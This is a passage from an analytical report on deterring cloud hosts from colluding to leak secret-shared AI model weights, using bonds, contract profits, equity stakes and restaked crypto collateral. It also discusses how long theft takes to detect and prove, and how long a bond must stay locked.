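One way is to raise the threshold to four, so that every coalition needs at least one rich host. The rich hosts then post $14 billion each and the total is $34 billion, but the developer loses the model if any two hosts fail. Giving the rich hosts more shares may work better, and Lin and colleagues note that their condition also covers such weighted schemes. Suppose each rich host holds two shares, each poor host holds one, and any four of the seven shares rebuild the weights. The three poor hosts hold too few shares to steal the model on their own, but a rich host and two poor ones can still collude, so each rich host must post $16 billion and the total is $38 billion.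 The developer can recover the weights after losing any two hosts except the two rich ones. However, those two can now steal the model without a third accomplice, which makes the conspiracy easier to arrange, although they would have $32 billion at stake.

### Future profits as a substitute for a bond

A host with a valuable contract already has something to lose. Becker and the economist George Stigler made a similar point about police officers and inspectors in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Officials who earn more than they could elsewhere have a reason to refuse bribes, because dismissal would end the extra income. To avoid attracting people who only want the higher pay, Becker and Stigler suggested charging officials an entrance fee and giving them a pension if they served honestly until retirement. The fee works like a bond that earns interest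 through the extra pay and is repaid through the pension.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler applied this reasoning to companies in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller can profit once by secretly lowering its quality, but it then loses its customers. It stays honest if its price is far enough above its costs that the present value of the future premiums exceeds the gain from cheating. This works without a court if customers find out and leave.

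Anthropic's amended prospectus shows the minimum payments it will owe its main hosts even if it does not use the capacity. Sean lists these payments, and the table converts them to profit using the operating margins of Google Cloud (36%) and Amazon's cloud business (39%). The Microsoft division that includes its cloud business earned 53%, but it also sells Office software, so the table uses Amazon's margin for Microsoft too. The last column discounts the profits to the start of each contract at an assumed 10% a year.

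| Host | Minimum payments | Contract ends | Average per year | Profit per year | Present value of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $30 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion | $4.3 billion | $26 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $6.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $12 billion |

All three present values exceed the middle bond of $6.7 billion. Google's may be much higher, because Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

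But the figures assume the host would earn nothing from the capacity after losing Anthropic. In Klein and Leffler's terms, only the premium counts, which is what the host earns from Anthropic beyond what another customer would pay. That premium may be small while computing capacity is scarce. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take up new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Amazon's cloud business has $578 billion of orders still to fill, and Microsoft has $677 billion.

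If each host needed three months to find a new customer at the same price, it would lose a quarter's revenue and save little, because it has already paid most of the costs. The lost revenue would be $4.1 billion for Google, $2.8 billion for Amazon and $1.7 billion for Microsoft. The loss would be greater if demand for computing collapsed, since a guaranteed payment until 2033 or 2036 is worth most in a slump. A host considering a theft in 2026 would have to guess how likely such a collapse is.

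A developer could deliberately pay a host a premium. To give Amazon $6.7 billion to lose over ten years, Anthropic would have to pay $1.1 billion a year above the market price, or 10% of the average yearly payment. The premium would be 8% for Google and 21% for Microsoft, whose contract is smaller and shorter. A cheaper method, suggested by Becker and Stigler's pension, is to hold back part of the ordinary payment. If Anthropic kept 20% of each bill in escrow, the balance would reach $6.7 billion in two years for Google, three for Amazon and five for Microsoft. The hosts would not have to post cash up front, but the weights would have little protection in the first year.

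### Shares in the developer

Amazon and Google also own large parts of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google's at 13.4%, worth $147 billion. If Amazon converted all its notes, its stake would be worth $128 billion more.

How much of this value a theft would destroy depends on how investors react. A cautious estimate assumes that the theft wipes out only the $7.5 billion that a flagship earns over its sales life. Amazon would bear $1.1 billion of that loss and Google $1.0 billion. If Anthropic's share price fell 7.5%, the drop that Shamis and colleagues assumed for a provider caught colluding, Amazon would lose $12 billion and Google $11 billion. The 7.5% figure fits Anthropic, as the victim of a breach, better than it fits the hosts.

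Shares have one advantage over a bond, because their price falls when a leak becomes known, even if nobody can prove who was responsible. But a host can sell its shares before it commits the theft, whereas it cannot withdraw a bond. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting stock held mainly by strategic partners generally turns into ordinary voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale would still attract attention.

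These hosts also compete with Anthropic, Google through its Gemini models and Amazon through Nova. If a leak cost Anthropic $7.5 billion in profit and Google's own models captured a fifth of that, Google would gain $1.5 billion and lose $1.0 billion on its Anthropic shares. Google could also use the stolen weights to improve Gemini. Google has more to lose from a leak than any other host, but it is also one of the companies best able to profit from one, so its stake in Anthropic may not be enough to keep it honest.

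### Adding up what hosts could lose

The next table adds the hosting and share losses. The cautious column uses three months of idle capacity and the loss of one flagship's earnings. The generous column uses the full present value of the contract profits and a 7.5% fall in Anthropic's share price. It leaves out any shares that Microsoft owns.

| Host | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
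| Google | $5.1 billion | $41 billion |
| Amazon | $3.9 billion | $38 billion |
| Microsoft | $1.7 billion | $12 billion |
| Together | $10.7 billion | $91 billion |

At a 50% chance of proof, the losses in the cautious estimate would deter these three from selling for up to about $5 billion, and those in the generous estimate for up to about $45 billion. Either would be enough to deter a sale to a covert commercial buyer. In the middle case, the cautious estimate leaves a gap of $9.3 billion, which the three could close by posting bonds of $3.1 billion each. Neither estimate comes close to the $200 billion needed for the largest test value.

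A developer cannot apply these reductions to every coalition. On the cautious estimate, Microsoft and two small hosts might together have little more than $1.7 billion at stake. Short contracts also provide little security. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic can be ended on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about three months' profit from them.

A theft would also damage the host's reputation. A cloud company stores valuable data for thousands of customers, and a proven theft from one would worry the rest. If Amazon lost 5% of its $578 billion in orders, it would lose about $11 billion in profit at a 39% margin. The 5% is only an assumption, and the loss could be smaller because most of those customers have signed contracts and may have nowhere better to go while capacity is short. A developer would be unwise to reduce a bond based on such an uncertain estimate.

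### Could the developer carry out the threat?

The hosting profits deter theft only if the developer would leave a dishonest host. Anthropic's contracts make that difficult. The company must pay Google and Amazon their minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg, so it cannot punish either host just by moving its work elsewhere. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it. The Microsoft contract allows cancellation for breach or undelivered capacity. A host therefore loses nothing if Anthropic suspects theft but cannot prove it.

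Even proof of a leak might not prevent a dispute. The host could dismiss the employees involved, improve its security and argue that it had remedied the breach. The developer could answer that nobody can reliably retrieve every copy of a file. To avoid this dispute, the developer could specify in the contract that a leak of weights is a breach the host cannot remedy.

Anthropic would also hurt itself by leaving the three clouds. They account for $276.2 billion, or 31%, of the $895.4 billion that Nolan reports it has committed to spend. To replace their capacity quickly, Anthropic would have to buy more of the expensive short-term computing that had already cut its third-quarter margin. The clouds also sell Claude through their marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $7.5 billion a quarter at third-quarter sales. A successful theft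 requires three guilty hosts, so Anthropic might have to leave all three of its largest suppliers at once. It would have few alternatives and would still owe most of its other suppliers, since Tully finds that 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure deals, by value, are non-cancellable.

A developer in that position would more likely stay and demand a lower price, since its right to cancel gives it some bargaining power. A 10% discount over the whole Amazon contract has a present value of $6.8 billion, about the same as the middle bond. The same discount is worth $8.3 billion for Google and $3.2 billion for Microsoft. The total is $18.3 billion, slightly less than the $20 billion required. But hosts that know how much the developer needs them may refuse, or agree to a much smaller discount.

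The threat also weakens as the contracts near their end. With a year left, Google's remaining profit under the minimum payments is about $6 billion and Microsoft's $2.6 billion, though they would have more to lose if they expected the developer to renew. By then, the newest model may be worth more to a buyer than any model was when the hosts signed.

A posted bond avoids most of these difficulties because the arbiter can take it while the host keeps running the model, so the developer does not have to find another supplier first. A host could still retaliate by giving other customers priority for scarce chips, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its cloud providers may do this for their own reasons. The bond agreement would have to treat this retaliation as a further breach, or the developer might hesitate to file a claim against a host it cannot replace.

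## What restaking pools could supply

A host that lacks the cash for a bond might try to back its promise with cryptocurrency that other people have pledged. Restaking pools hold such pledges, and a program can seize them without a lawsuit. The largest pool, EigenCloud, held about $4.1 billion at the start of December 2026. That is more than the $3.3 billion that five hosts together need at the smallest test value, but about an eighth of the $33.3 billion they need at the middle value. Most of the pool would also be unavailable to any one developer.

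### From deposit to forfeiture

The Ethereum blockchain relies on validators, who lock up its currency, ether, as a guarantee that they will keep its records honestly. A validator who signs two conflicting records forfeits some of that ether. Restaking lets the owner pledge the same ether to other services for extra fees. Eigen Labs introduced the practice in 2023 with EigenLayer, which it renamed EigenCloud in 2025.

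A depositor places ether, or a token that represents staked ether, in EigenCloud's contracts and chooses an operator, a company that does the work for one or more services. The depositor still owns the ether, but the operator decides which services may take it. A developer using the system for weights would set up a service, and the five hosts would be its operators.

Each operator allocates part of its deposits to a service. EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* gives the example of an operator with 100 ether that allocates 10 to one group of tasks and 5 to another. The operator can lose at most those 10 ether for a fault in the first group, and a fault in either group leaves the unallocated 85 untouched.

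EigenCloud lets a service slash, or seize, an operator's stake for any reason, up to the allocated amount, without proof that a blockchain can check. After seven days, the contracts destroy the money or send it to a recipient that the service named when it created the group of operators. If validators hold the ether directly, the contracts can only lock it up permanently. EigenCloud's *Design Slashing* describes a committee that can veto a penalty, which could reassure hosts that fear invented claims.

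A depositor who wants to leave must request a withdrawal and wait about 14 days, according to EigenCloud's *Safety Delays*. An operator removing stake from a service waits equally long. The stake remains at risk during the wait, but two weeks is very little time to discover and prove a theft of weights. A service also cannot count on all the stake currently allocated to it, because withdrawals and removals may already be under way, according to *Stake Guarantee Window*, a post on EigenLayer's forum.

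Symbiotic, a competitor, keeps deposits in separate vaults, each with its own rules. One vault, which ether.fi manages for a single network, has a seven-day cycle and holds about $18 million. The smallest test value would require 36 vaults of that size for each host.

### Current size and the fall from $22 billion

The next table uses figures from DefiLlama, a website that tracks deposits in blockchain contracts. It compares each pool with the total bond for five hosts at a 50% chance of proof.

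| Pool | Deposits | Share of $3.3 billion | Share of $33.3 billion | Share of $333 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCloud, December 2, 2026 | $4.15 billion | 124% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Symbiotic, November 20, 2026 | $0.23 billion | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 13 smaller pools together, December 2, 2026 | $0.53 billion | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |

The smaller pools include Jito Restaking, on the Solana blockchain, which holds at most $0.53 billion on this count. The total for the smaller pools is uncertain. On November 24, DefiLlama listed the same number of smaller pools at $2.7 billion. The listed total fell by $2.1 billion over the next eight days while EigenCloud's hardly changed, probably because DefiLlama changed what it counts. Even with the higher figure, all the pools together would hold only about a fifth of the middle requirement.

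Some published figures for EigenCloud are much too high. BlockEden.xyz's *EigenLayer's $16B Restaking Trap* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for early 2026, and its *EigenLayer's $19.5B Restaking Empire* (2026) has a larger figure in its title. DefiLlama shows $12.2 billion at the end of January and $8.8 billion a month later. The pool last held $16 billion around the end of October 2025 and $19 billion around the end of August, so the posts may have repeated old figures.

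Deposits in EigenCloud peaked at $22.1 billion on August 14, 2025, when one ether cost about $4,600. By November 25, 2026, the price was $1,639, according to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained*, and the pool held $4.25 billion. If all the deposits were ether, the pool shrank from about 4.8 million ether to 2.6 million, or 46%, while the price fell 64%. Both withdrawals and the falling price therefore reduced the pool's dollar value.

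The most recent decline is almost entirely due to ether's price. *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) shows ether at $2,689 on October 6, and the price then fell 39%. EigenCloud's deposits lost the same percentage of their value between the end of September and November 25.

Depositors had left earlier because few services were paying for the protection. EigenCloud's monthly fees fell from $19 million in January 2025 to $0.16 million in November 2026. DefiLlama's June 2026 dashboard, *EIGENLAYER IS DEAD, LONG LIVE EIGENCLOUD*, put fees at $12.4 million a year and subsidies to attract users at $56.9 million. In October, Maldonado's *Restaking después de la fiebre* (2026) reported that ether.fi was abandoning restaking, the business that had made it famous. BlockEden.xyz blames an earlier fall on the introduction of slashing, but as ether rose, the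 pool's value more than doubled in the four months after EigenCloud turned slashing on in April 2025.

### When one stake guarantees several services

In EigenLayer's original model, a validator pledged its whole stake to every service it supported, which *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) calls atomic restaking. Suppose a group of validators has $1 billion at stake, guarantees three services, and could steal $0.5 billion from each. The stake is twice what the group could steal from any one service, but the group can rob all three at once, gaining $1.5 billion and losing $1 billion.

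Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, calculate how much surplus stake keeps one failure from leading to others. They require that any group of validators able to rob a set of services has a stake of at least (1 + γ) times the profit. If an accident, such as a software error, destroys a fraction ψ of all the stake, the total loss then stays below

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

With a 10% surplus, an accident that destroys 0.1% of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%, including the stake lost in every attack that the accident makes profitable.

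Let D be the stake the accident destroys and B the stake of the validators who attack afterwards. They attack only if their profit is greater than B. Before the accident, these validators and those who lost stake could together have carried out the same attack, so (1 + γ) times the profit was at most B + D. Therefore (1 + γ)B is less than B + D, which means B is less than D/γ.

Without surplus stake, even a very small accidental loss can lead to the loss of everything staked. Durvasula and Roughgarden give an example with two validators whose combined stake exactly equals the prize. If the smaller one loses its stake, the larger one can profit by taking the prize. The bond formula V/(kp) also includes no surplus, because it gives the break-even amount. A 10% surplus would raise each bond in the middle case from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion.

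A fall in the price of ether reduces the value of every stake at once, while the dollar value of stolen weights stays the same. To survive a 39% fall, a network needs a surplus of 64% beforehand. If its stakes are initially worth twice the possible profits, the same fall cuts its surplus from 100% to 22% and raises the limit on the total loss from 2ψ to about 5.5ψ.

A developer would also struggle to check the condition, because it covers every service in the network. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that a service's safety depends on the collateral of arbitrarily many others. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that no test based only on the part of the network around a service can rule out every attack. They do find such a test that works if attackers admit only accomplices who add more profit than they put at risk. It protects stake pledged exclusively to the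 service, or to a group of services that apply the test together.

Under EigenCloud's present rules, only one service can slash a given unit of stake at any time. But Ethereum can still take the same ether for a validator's own faults. In *Unraveling a Curious Edge Case in EigenLayer's Slashing Accounting*, EllipticPoint describes a case where a service slashes half of a 32-ether deposit and Ethereum then takes 16 ether. The two penalties overlap, so the owner keeps 8 ether and the service's part shrinks from 16 to 8. A developer that relied on the full 16 would have had too small a bond.

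### What one developer could use

If the five hosts could divide the whole of EigenCloud equally, each would have a bond of $0.83 billion. At a 50% chance of proof, three of them would together expect to lose $1.24 billion, so the pool would deter sales of the weights up to that price. The next table reduces this to a more realistic figure. It assumes that a quarter of the pool is allocated to one developer and that a quick sale of the collateral requires a 10% discount. It also applies the 39% fall that ether went through in the autumn of 2026.

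| Stake counted | Amount | Highest sale price deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Entire pool | $4.15 billion | $1.24 billion |
| A quarter, allocated to this developer alone | $1.04 billion | $0.31 billion |
| The same quarter after a 39% price fall | $0.63 billion | $0.19 billion |
| After a 10% discount on a quick sale | $0.57 billion | $0.17 billion |

The sale discount matters most to a developer that wants compensation. A thief loses the stake whatever the developer sells it for, so the discount weakens deterrence only if the thief would also have had to sell at a discount. Converting staked ether into cash can also take time. Thompson reports that the queue of validators waiting to leave Ethereum passed $2 billion in October 2026 after the wallet company MetaMask began precautionary withdrawals.

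Even before the discount, this part of the pool would be too small to deter the covert commercial buyer, for whom the earlier estimate of V was $0.5 billion. Deterring that buyer would take total bonds of $1.7 billion, or $2.7 billion with a margin for the price fall, which is two-thirds of everything in EigenCloud.

The pool could grow if a developer paid depositors well, since its present size reflects how little services pay. In 2025, validators had more than 30 million ether staked on Ethereum, over ten times what EigenCloud now holds. At $1,639 each, 30 million ether are worth $49 billion. The middle case needs $33.3 billion, or $55 billion with the same margin for a price fall. So even if EigenCloud attracted all 30 million, it could not safely cover the middle case.

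### Punishing a thief before it can leave

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden ask when a blockchain can make an attack expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. The attack they study leads honest users to accept conflicting records, which can let someone spend the same coins twice. To punish it, the honest participants need evidence identifying at least some of the culprits. They must receive this "certificate of guilt" before the culprits sell their stake, and then agree on who has lost what.

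Whether a protocol can guarantee targeted punishment depends on communication and on how much stake the attacker controls. If honest participants may be offline, no protocol can guarantee it against an attacker with half the stake or more. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the threshold drops to a third, because the attacker can sell its stake before anyone notices. But if honest participants stay online and delays have a known maximum, Budish and colleagues construct a protocol that works against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake.

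These theorems do not cover stolen weights directly, but delay poses the same problem. Budish and colleagues justify Ethereum's long withdrawal delays on the grounds that honest people may need days or weeks to contact one another in an emergency. However, a buyer can use stolen weights in secret indefinitely, so there is no known limit on how long a leak can stay hidden.

Proving misconduct is a greater difficulty. A validator that votes for two conflicting records signs both, but hosts can pool their shares without signing anything. A similar problem appears in the proof for offline participants, where two equally large groups each claim that they never heard from the other, and someone who arrives later cannot tell which group is lying. After a leak, the developer and the hosts can accuse each other in the same way.

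### Faults that only people can judge

Eigen Labs proposed a method for settling disputes that a program cannot decide. It calls a fault "objective" if a program can verify it, as with two conflicting signatures, and "intersubjective" if any reasonable observer would recognize it, as when a service reports that a bitcoin costs one dollar. Operators stake EIGEN, the project's own token, as a guarantee against intersubjective faults, and the penalty works by splitting the token into two versions.

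Suppose there are 100 million tokens, 20 million of them staked with operators accused of a fault. A challenger destroys one million of its own tokens and creates a new version of EIGEN. Everyone except those who staked with the accused operators can exchange old tokens for new ones through a contract, and the challenger gets its million back in the new version. Exchanges and users then decide which version to accept. If they choose the new one, the 20 million old tokens become worthless, and each of the 80 million new tokens could be worth 25% more than an old one was. If they ignore it, the challenger loses its million.

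The cost to the challenger discourages frivolous accusations. A challenge must also remove a minimum share of all tokens, because changing versions burdens everyone who uses them. Stakers must wait before withdrawing, which gives others time to create the new version. A separate form of the token lets people who lend or trade EIGEN claim the accepted version later. Eigen Labs describes the procedure as a last resort. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) called it unfinished when the company announced it, and Eigen Labs said the first release implemented the design only to a limited extent.

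The proposal does not cover leaks of weights. Eigen Labs gives collusion in secret sharing as its example of a fault that nobody can punish. The secret's owner may know it leaked, but outsiders cannot tell whether the owner or the keepers leaked it. Eigen Labs' only remedy is to use many independent keepers so that collusion is difficult, and five hosts are too few for that.

This is too pessimistic for some weight leaks. If a competitor's servers turn out to hold a copy, or a former employee of the buyer produces documents, observers might agree on what happened. The jointly generated decryption key described earlier could also make a leak an objective fault, but the buyer has no reason to reveal the key.

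Even when observers agree, splitting the token could not take enough money. Stakers had only $30.5 million of EIGEN pledged at the start of December 2026, less than 1% of the total bond for the smallest test value. All the EIGEN in circulation was worth $113 million. The price is also unstable. Basis Desk's *EIGEN Falls 48% as EigenCloud Collateral Drops to $4.52B* (2026) reports that the token lost almost half its value in four weeks.

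A developer could get a human decision more simply by giving an arbitration panel control of the slashing contract, since EigenCloud already allows slashing without proof on the blockchain. The blockchain would then hold the collateral in escrow and carry out the panel's decisions. The panel could hear witnesses and take collateral other than EIGEN, but it would have the same difficulty as a court in deciding who was responsible. Under EigenCloud's standard delay, it would also have to rule within about two weeks of a host starting to leave.

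### Whose money a leaking host would lose

Depositors own the stake behind an operator, so they bear most of the loss if the operator leaks the weights. In Lin and colleagues' condition, a penalty counts only to the extent that the guilty coalition bears it. Durvasula and Roughgarden likewise assume that attackers lose their own stake. If a host owns a fraction s of the stake behind it, the required bond rises to

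B = V/(skp).

If each host owns 5% of its stake (an assumed figure), the middle case requires $133 billion per host instead of $6.7 billion. On the same assumption, all of EigenCloud's stake would deter only sales worth up to $62 million. Delegated stake therefore has the same weakness as an insured bond.

The threat of losing depositors and the fees they bring would do little to deter a dishonest operator. In the month to December 2, 2026, EigenCloud's services paid fees at a combined annual rate of $2.1 million. An operator that received all of it for ten years would earn $21 million, which is negligible next to its share of a sale worth hundreds of millions.

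Depositors could also choose their operators carefully, and EigenCloud makes them responsible for monitoring where their stake goes. They can see allocations on the blockchain, but they are no more likely than a lender to notice three hosts secretly combining their shares. They could instead require a host to repay them if they lose their stake through its misconduct. This would restore the deterrent for a host rich enough to have posted its own bond, but a poorer host probably couldn't repay its depositors.

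The most reliable solution is for the developer to accept only stake that the host itself owns. EigenCloud's contracts could still hold and slash it, but the billions that other people have deposited would no longer help, and the host's own balance sheet would again limit the size of the bond. The host would also have to post more in ether than in dollars, since it would need $10.9 billion of ether to have $6.7 billion left after a 39% fall in the price.

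## How long the bond must stay locked

EigenCloud releases an operator's stake about 14 days after the operator asks to leave, but proving a theft of trade secrets usually takes years. If three hosts sell the weights the day before they return their shares, their bonds deter them only if the money is still in escrow when the evidence turns up. If evidence typically takes two years to turn up, a bond with a 14-day lock-up would have to be about 76 times as large as one locked indefinitely to deter theft equally well. With a five-year lock-up, it would have to be only about 1.2 times as large.

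### From the theft to the proof

A developer can collect a bond only after it discovers that the weights have leaked, identifies the hosts responsible and proves the case to the arbiter.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the most regular figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices, which it calls dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Attackers using a program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. The intruders who last longest often hide in devices at the edge of a network, which usually lack monitoring (Mandiant, 2026).

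The 14-day median includes ransomware gangs, which announce themselves to demand payment, so 122 days is the more relevant figure. Even that is probably too short for hosts. In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim organization found the first evidence itself, but a guilty host will not report its own theft. A host also already holds a share of the weights, so it doesn't need to break into anyone's network or stay hidden there.

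Logs may disappear before anyone needs them. Kutscher warns that organizations that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot trace how a 400-day intrusion began. A developer that wants the bond locked for five years should therefore require five years of logs and have someone other than the host store them.

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took designs for the company's AI chips and data centers, though not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023, Google noticed a later upload within six days. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record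 of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

Google found the main theft around December 29, 2023, nineteen months after it began. It searched Ding's network history after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, they would have contained none of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023. The building's entry records were misleading because a colleague had scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China. A developer investigating a host would depend on similar records produced by the host's own staff.

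Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him on January 29, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The case was still on appeal in October, more than four years after the first upload, when the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

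The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. A bond contract can avoid this problem by treating any leak as a breach, whatever the host's motive and whoever the buyer is. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If Google needed 19 months to find a theft like that, three companies with their own lawyers and security staff could probably hide one for longer.

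The punishment was also very small compared with any bond considered here. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison*, reports a prison sentence of one day less than a year and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

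Three older cases show how much the delays in detecting theft and taking legal action vary. In March 2011 an engineer stole turbine-control software from American Superconductor for Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker. The company found its software in a Chinese turbine about three months later, and the engineer confessed that autumn, but a US jury did not convict Sinovel until January 2018. Hackers began copying consumer records from the credit bureau Equifax in May 2017. Equifax noticed in July, and US prosecutors charged four members of China's military in February 2020, none of whom has stood trial. Engineers who left Motorola for its Chinese competitor Hytera in 2008 took thousands of confidential documents. Motorola sued in 2017 and won a jury verdict in 2020.

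| Theft | Years to discovery | Discovery to naming a culprit | Naming to verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding), 2022 | 1.6 | same day | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| American Superconductor, 2011 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Equifax, 2017 | 0.2 | 2.5 | no trial | none |
| Motorola, 2008 | up to 9, including naming | – | 3 | about 12 |

Google knew the culprit as soon as it found the uploads, because they went to Ding's own account. A developer that finds its weights on a stranger's server would be closer to Equifax's position, because it would know about the loss but have several possible culprits.

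Any such list of known thefts understates how long thefts take to surface. A theft from 2022 that takes ten years to surface cannot appear in a table before 2032, and thefts of valuable model weights are too recent for anyone to have observed a long delay. Thefts that never surface reduce the chance that the developer ever gets proof, and locking the bond for longer does not help with those.

### The lock-up multiplier

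To show how the lock-up affects p in the bond formula V/(kp), let q be the chance that proof ever arrives, and let F(T) be the share of eventually proved leaks that the developer proves within T years. Then p = q × F(T), and the bond per host is

B = V/(k × q × F(T)).

A lock-up of T years therefore multiplies the bond by 1/F(T), compared with holding it forever.

Suppose, for illustration, that the median delay is two years and that a leak still hidden today always has the same chance of surfacing in the next month. This gives an exponential curve,

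F(T) = 1 − 2^(−T/2).

Fourteen days is 0.038 years, so F is about 1.3% and the multiplier is 76. The next table applies the curve to three colluding hosts with q = 0.5.

| Lock-up | F(T) | Multiplier | Bond for V = $1 billion | V = $10 billion | V = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3% | 76 | $50 billion | $505 billion | $5,048 billion |
| 1 year | 29% | 3.4 | $2.3 billion | $22.8 billion | $228 billion |
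| 2 years | 50% | 2.0 | $1.3 billion | $13.3 billion | $133 billion |
| 5 years | 82% | 1.2 | $0.81 billion | $8.1 billion | $81 billion |
| 10 years | 97% | 1.03 | $0.69 billion | $6.9 billion | $69 billion |

Most of the benefit of a longer lock-up comes in the first few years. Extending it from one year to five saves $14.7 billion per host in the middle case, and extending it from five to ten saves only another $1.2 billion.

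### Two weeks of restaked collateral

EigenCloud sets its withdrawal delay at 100,800 blocks, which is 14 days at Ethereum's 12 seconds per block, and its governance process can change it. The delay was originally 17.5 days. *Stake Guarantee Window* derives both numbers from the time a service needs to update its record of the available stake and finish the tasks it has assigned. A delay set this way suits faults that appear during the work, such as a wrong answer or a missed deadline.

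With an indefinite lock-up, EigenCloud's entire pool could deter sales of weights worth up to $1.24 billion. With a 14-day lock-up, it could deter a last-day sale only if the weights were worth no more than about $16 million. The assumed two-year median delay is not the main reason for this drop. Even if discovery were the only delay and had a median of 122 days, Mandiant's figure for espionage, the bond would have to be 13 times as large with a 14-day lock-up as with an indefinite lock-up.

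*ELIP 15*, a proposal to change EigenLayer's rules, acknowledges that longer commitments are hard to guarantee because depositors can add or remove stake without the operator's consent. It proposes vaults with a fixed term, and EigenCloud's *Duration Vaults* describes the version now in use. A vault accepts deposits for a limited time, then locks them and allocates them all to one group of operators. Nobody can withdraw early. Vaults accept tokens that represent staked ether, but not ether staked directly or the project's EIGEN token.

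A host could post a long-term bond by locking its own tokens in such a vault. The host would have to choose the term in advance, so one year of hosting followed by a five-year lock-up would require a six-year vault. If the host stayed for a second year, it would need another vault.

### What the known cases imply

The four thefts in the earlier table can serve as a rough substitute for the assumed curve. The victim or the prosecutors could name a culprit after 0.5, 1.6 and 2.7 years in three of the cases and after at most nine years in the fourth. Verdicts took 3.7, 6.9 and about 12 years. The last column omits Equifax because that case has no verdict.

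| Lock-up | Multiplier from the assumed curve | From the cases, if naming a culprit is enough | From the cases, if a verdict is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 76 | no case in time | no case in time |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 4 | no case in time |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 2 | no case in time |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two-year median fits quite well with the time taken to name a culprit in four well-known cases, but this is weak support because the cases are not a random sample. Even if they were, a result of three culprits out of four named within five years would be compatible with a true share of about 20% to 99%, and so with a multiplier of 1 to 5.

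Which of the last two columns applies depends on the contract. In the middle case, a five-year lock-up requires a bond of $20 billion per host if the developer has to win its claim before the lock-up ends, but $8.9 billion if filing a claim freezes the bond until the arbiter decides. Under the second arrangement, Google could have filed a claim against Ding after 1.6 years, and the bond would have stayed frozen until the verdict two years later.

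A developer could abuse the power to freeze the bond by filing a weak claim just before each release date. The contract could require the developer to show the arbiter some evidence against the particular host before the freeze takes effect. It could also require the developer to post a deposit, payable to the host if the claim fails, and set a deadline for the full case.

### Why an obsolete model still needs a bond

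The bond needs to stay locked after the model becomes obsolete, even though a host might reasonably ask for its money back then. A flagship model can lose most of its commercial value within a year, but a coalition of hosts that sells the weights on the first day is paid that day. The buyer bears the later loss of value, and the price already allows for it. If the developer released the bonds once the model was obsolete, the hosts could keep both the payment and the bonds by hiding the sale for a year.

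Obsolescence reduces the gain from a late sale. Suppose the hosts hold their shares for one year and the weights, initially worth $10 billion, lose half their value every five months, so they are worth $1.9 billion on the last day. With a five-year lock-up, a first-day sale is harder to deter than a last-day sale, because the last-day sale brings in so little. Deterring the first-day sale requires a bond of $7.6 billion, slightly less than the $8.1 billion in the table, because the developer has six years to prove the sale. With a 14-day lock-up, the last-day sale is harder to deter and requires a bond of $96 billion, even though the weights have lost four-fifths of their value by then.

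Obsolescence may also make a theft harder to prove. Lin and colleagues analyze a case in which each period of a buyer's use is equally likely to produce evidence. If the median time to exposure is two years, the coalition has a 29% chance of being exposed after one year of use and an 82% chance after five. But a buyer that replaces the stolen model after a year stops creating this evidence. The developer then depends on documents, former employees and mistakes like Ding's appearance at the conference, any of which could come late. The true probability of exposure may therefore rise faster than the exponential curve at first and then more slowly.

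### Bonds for successive models

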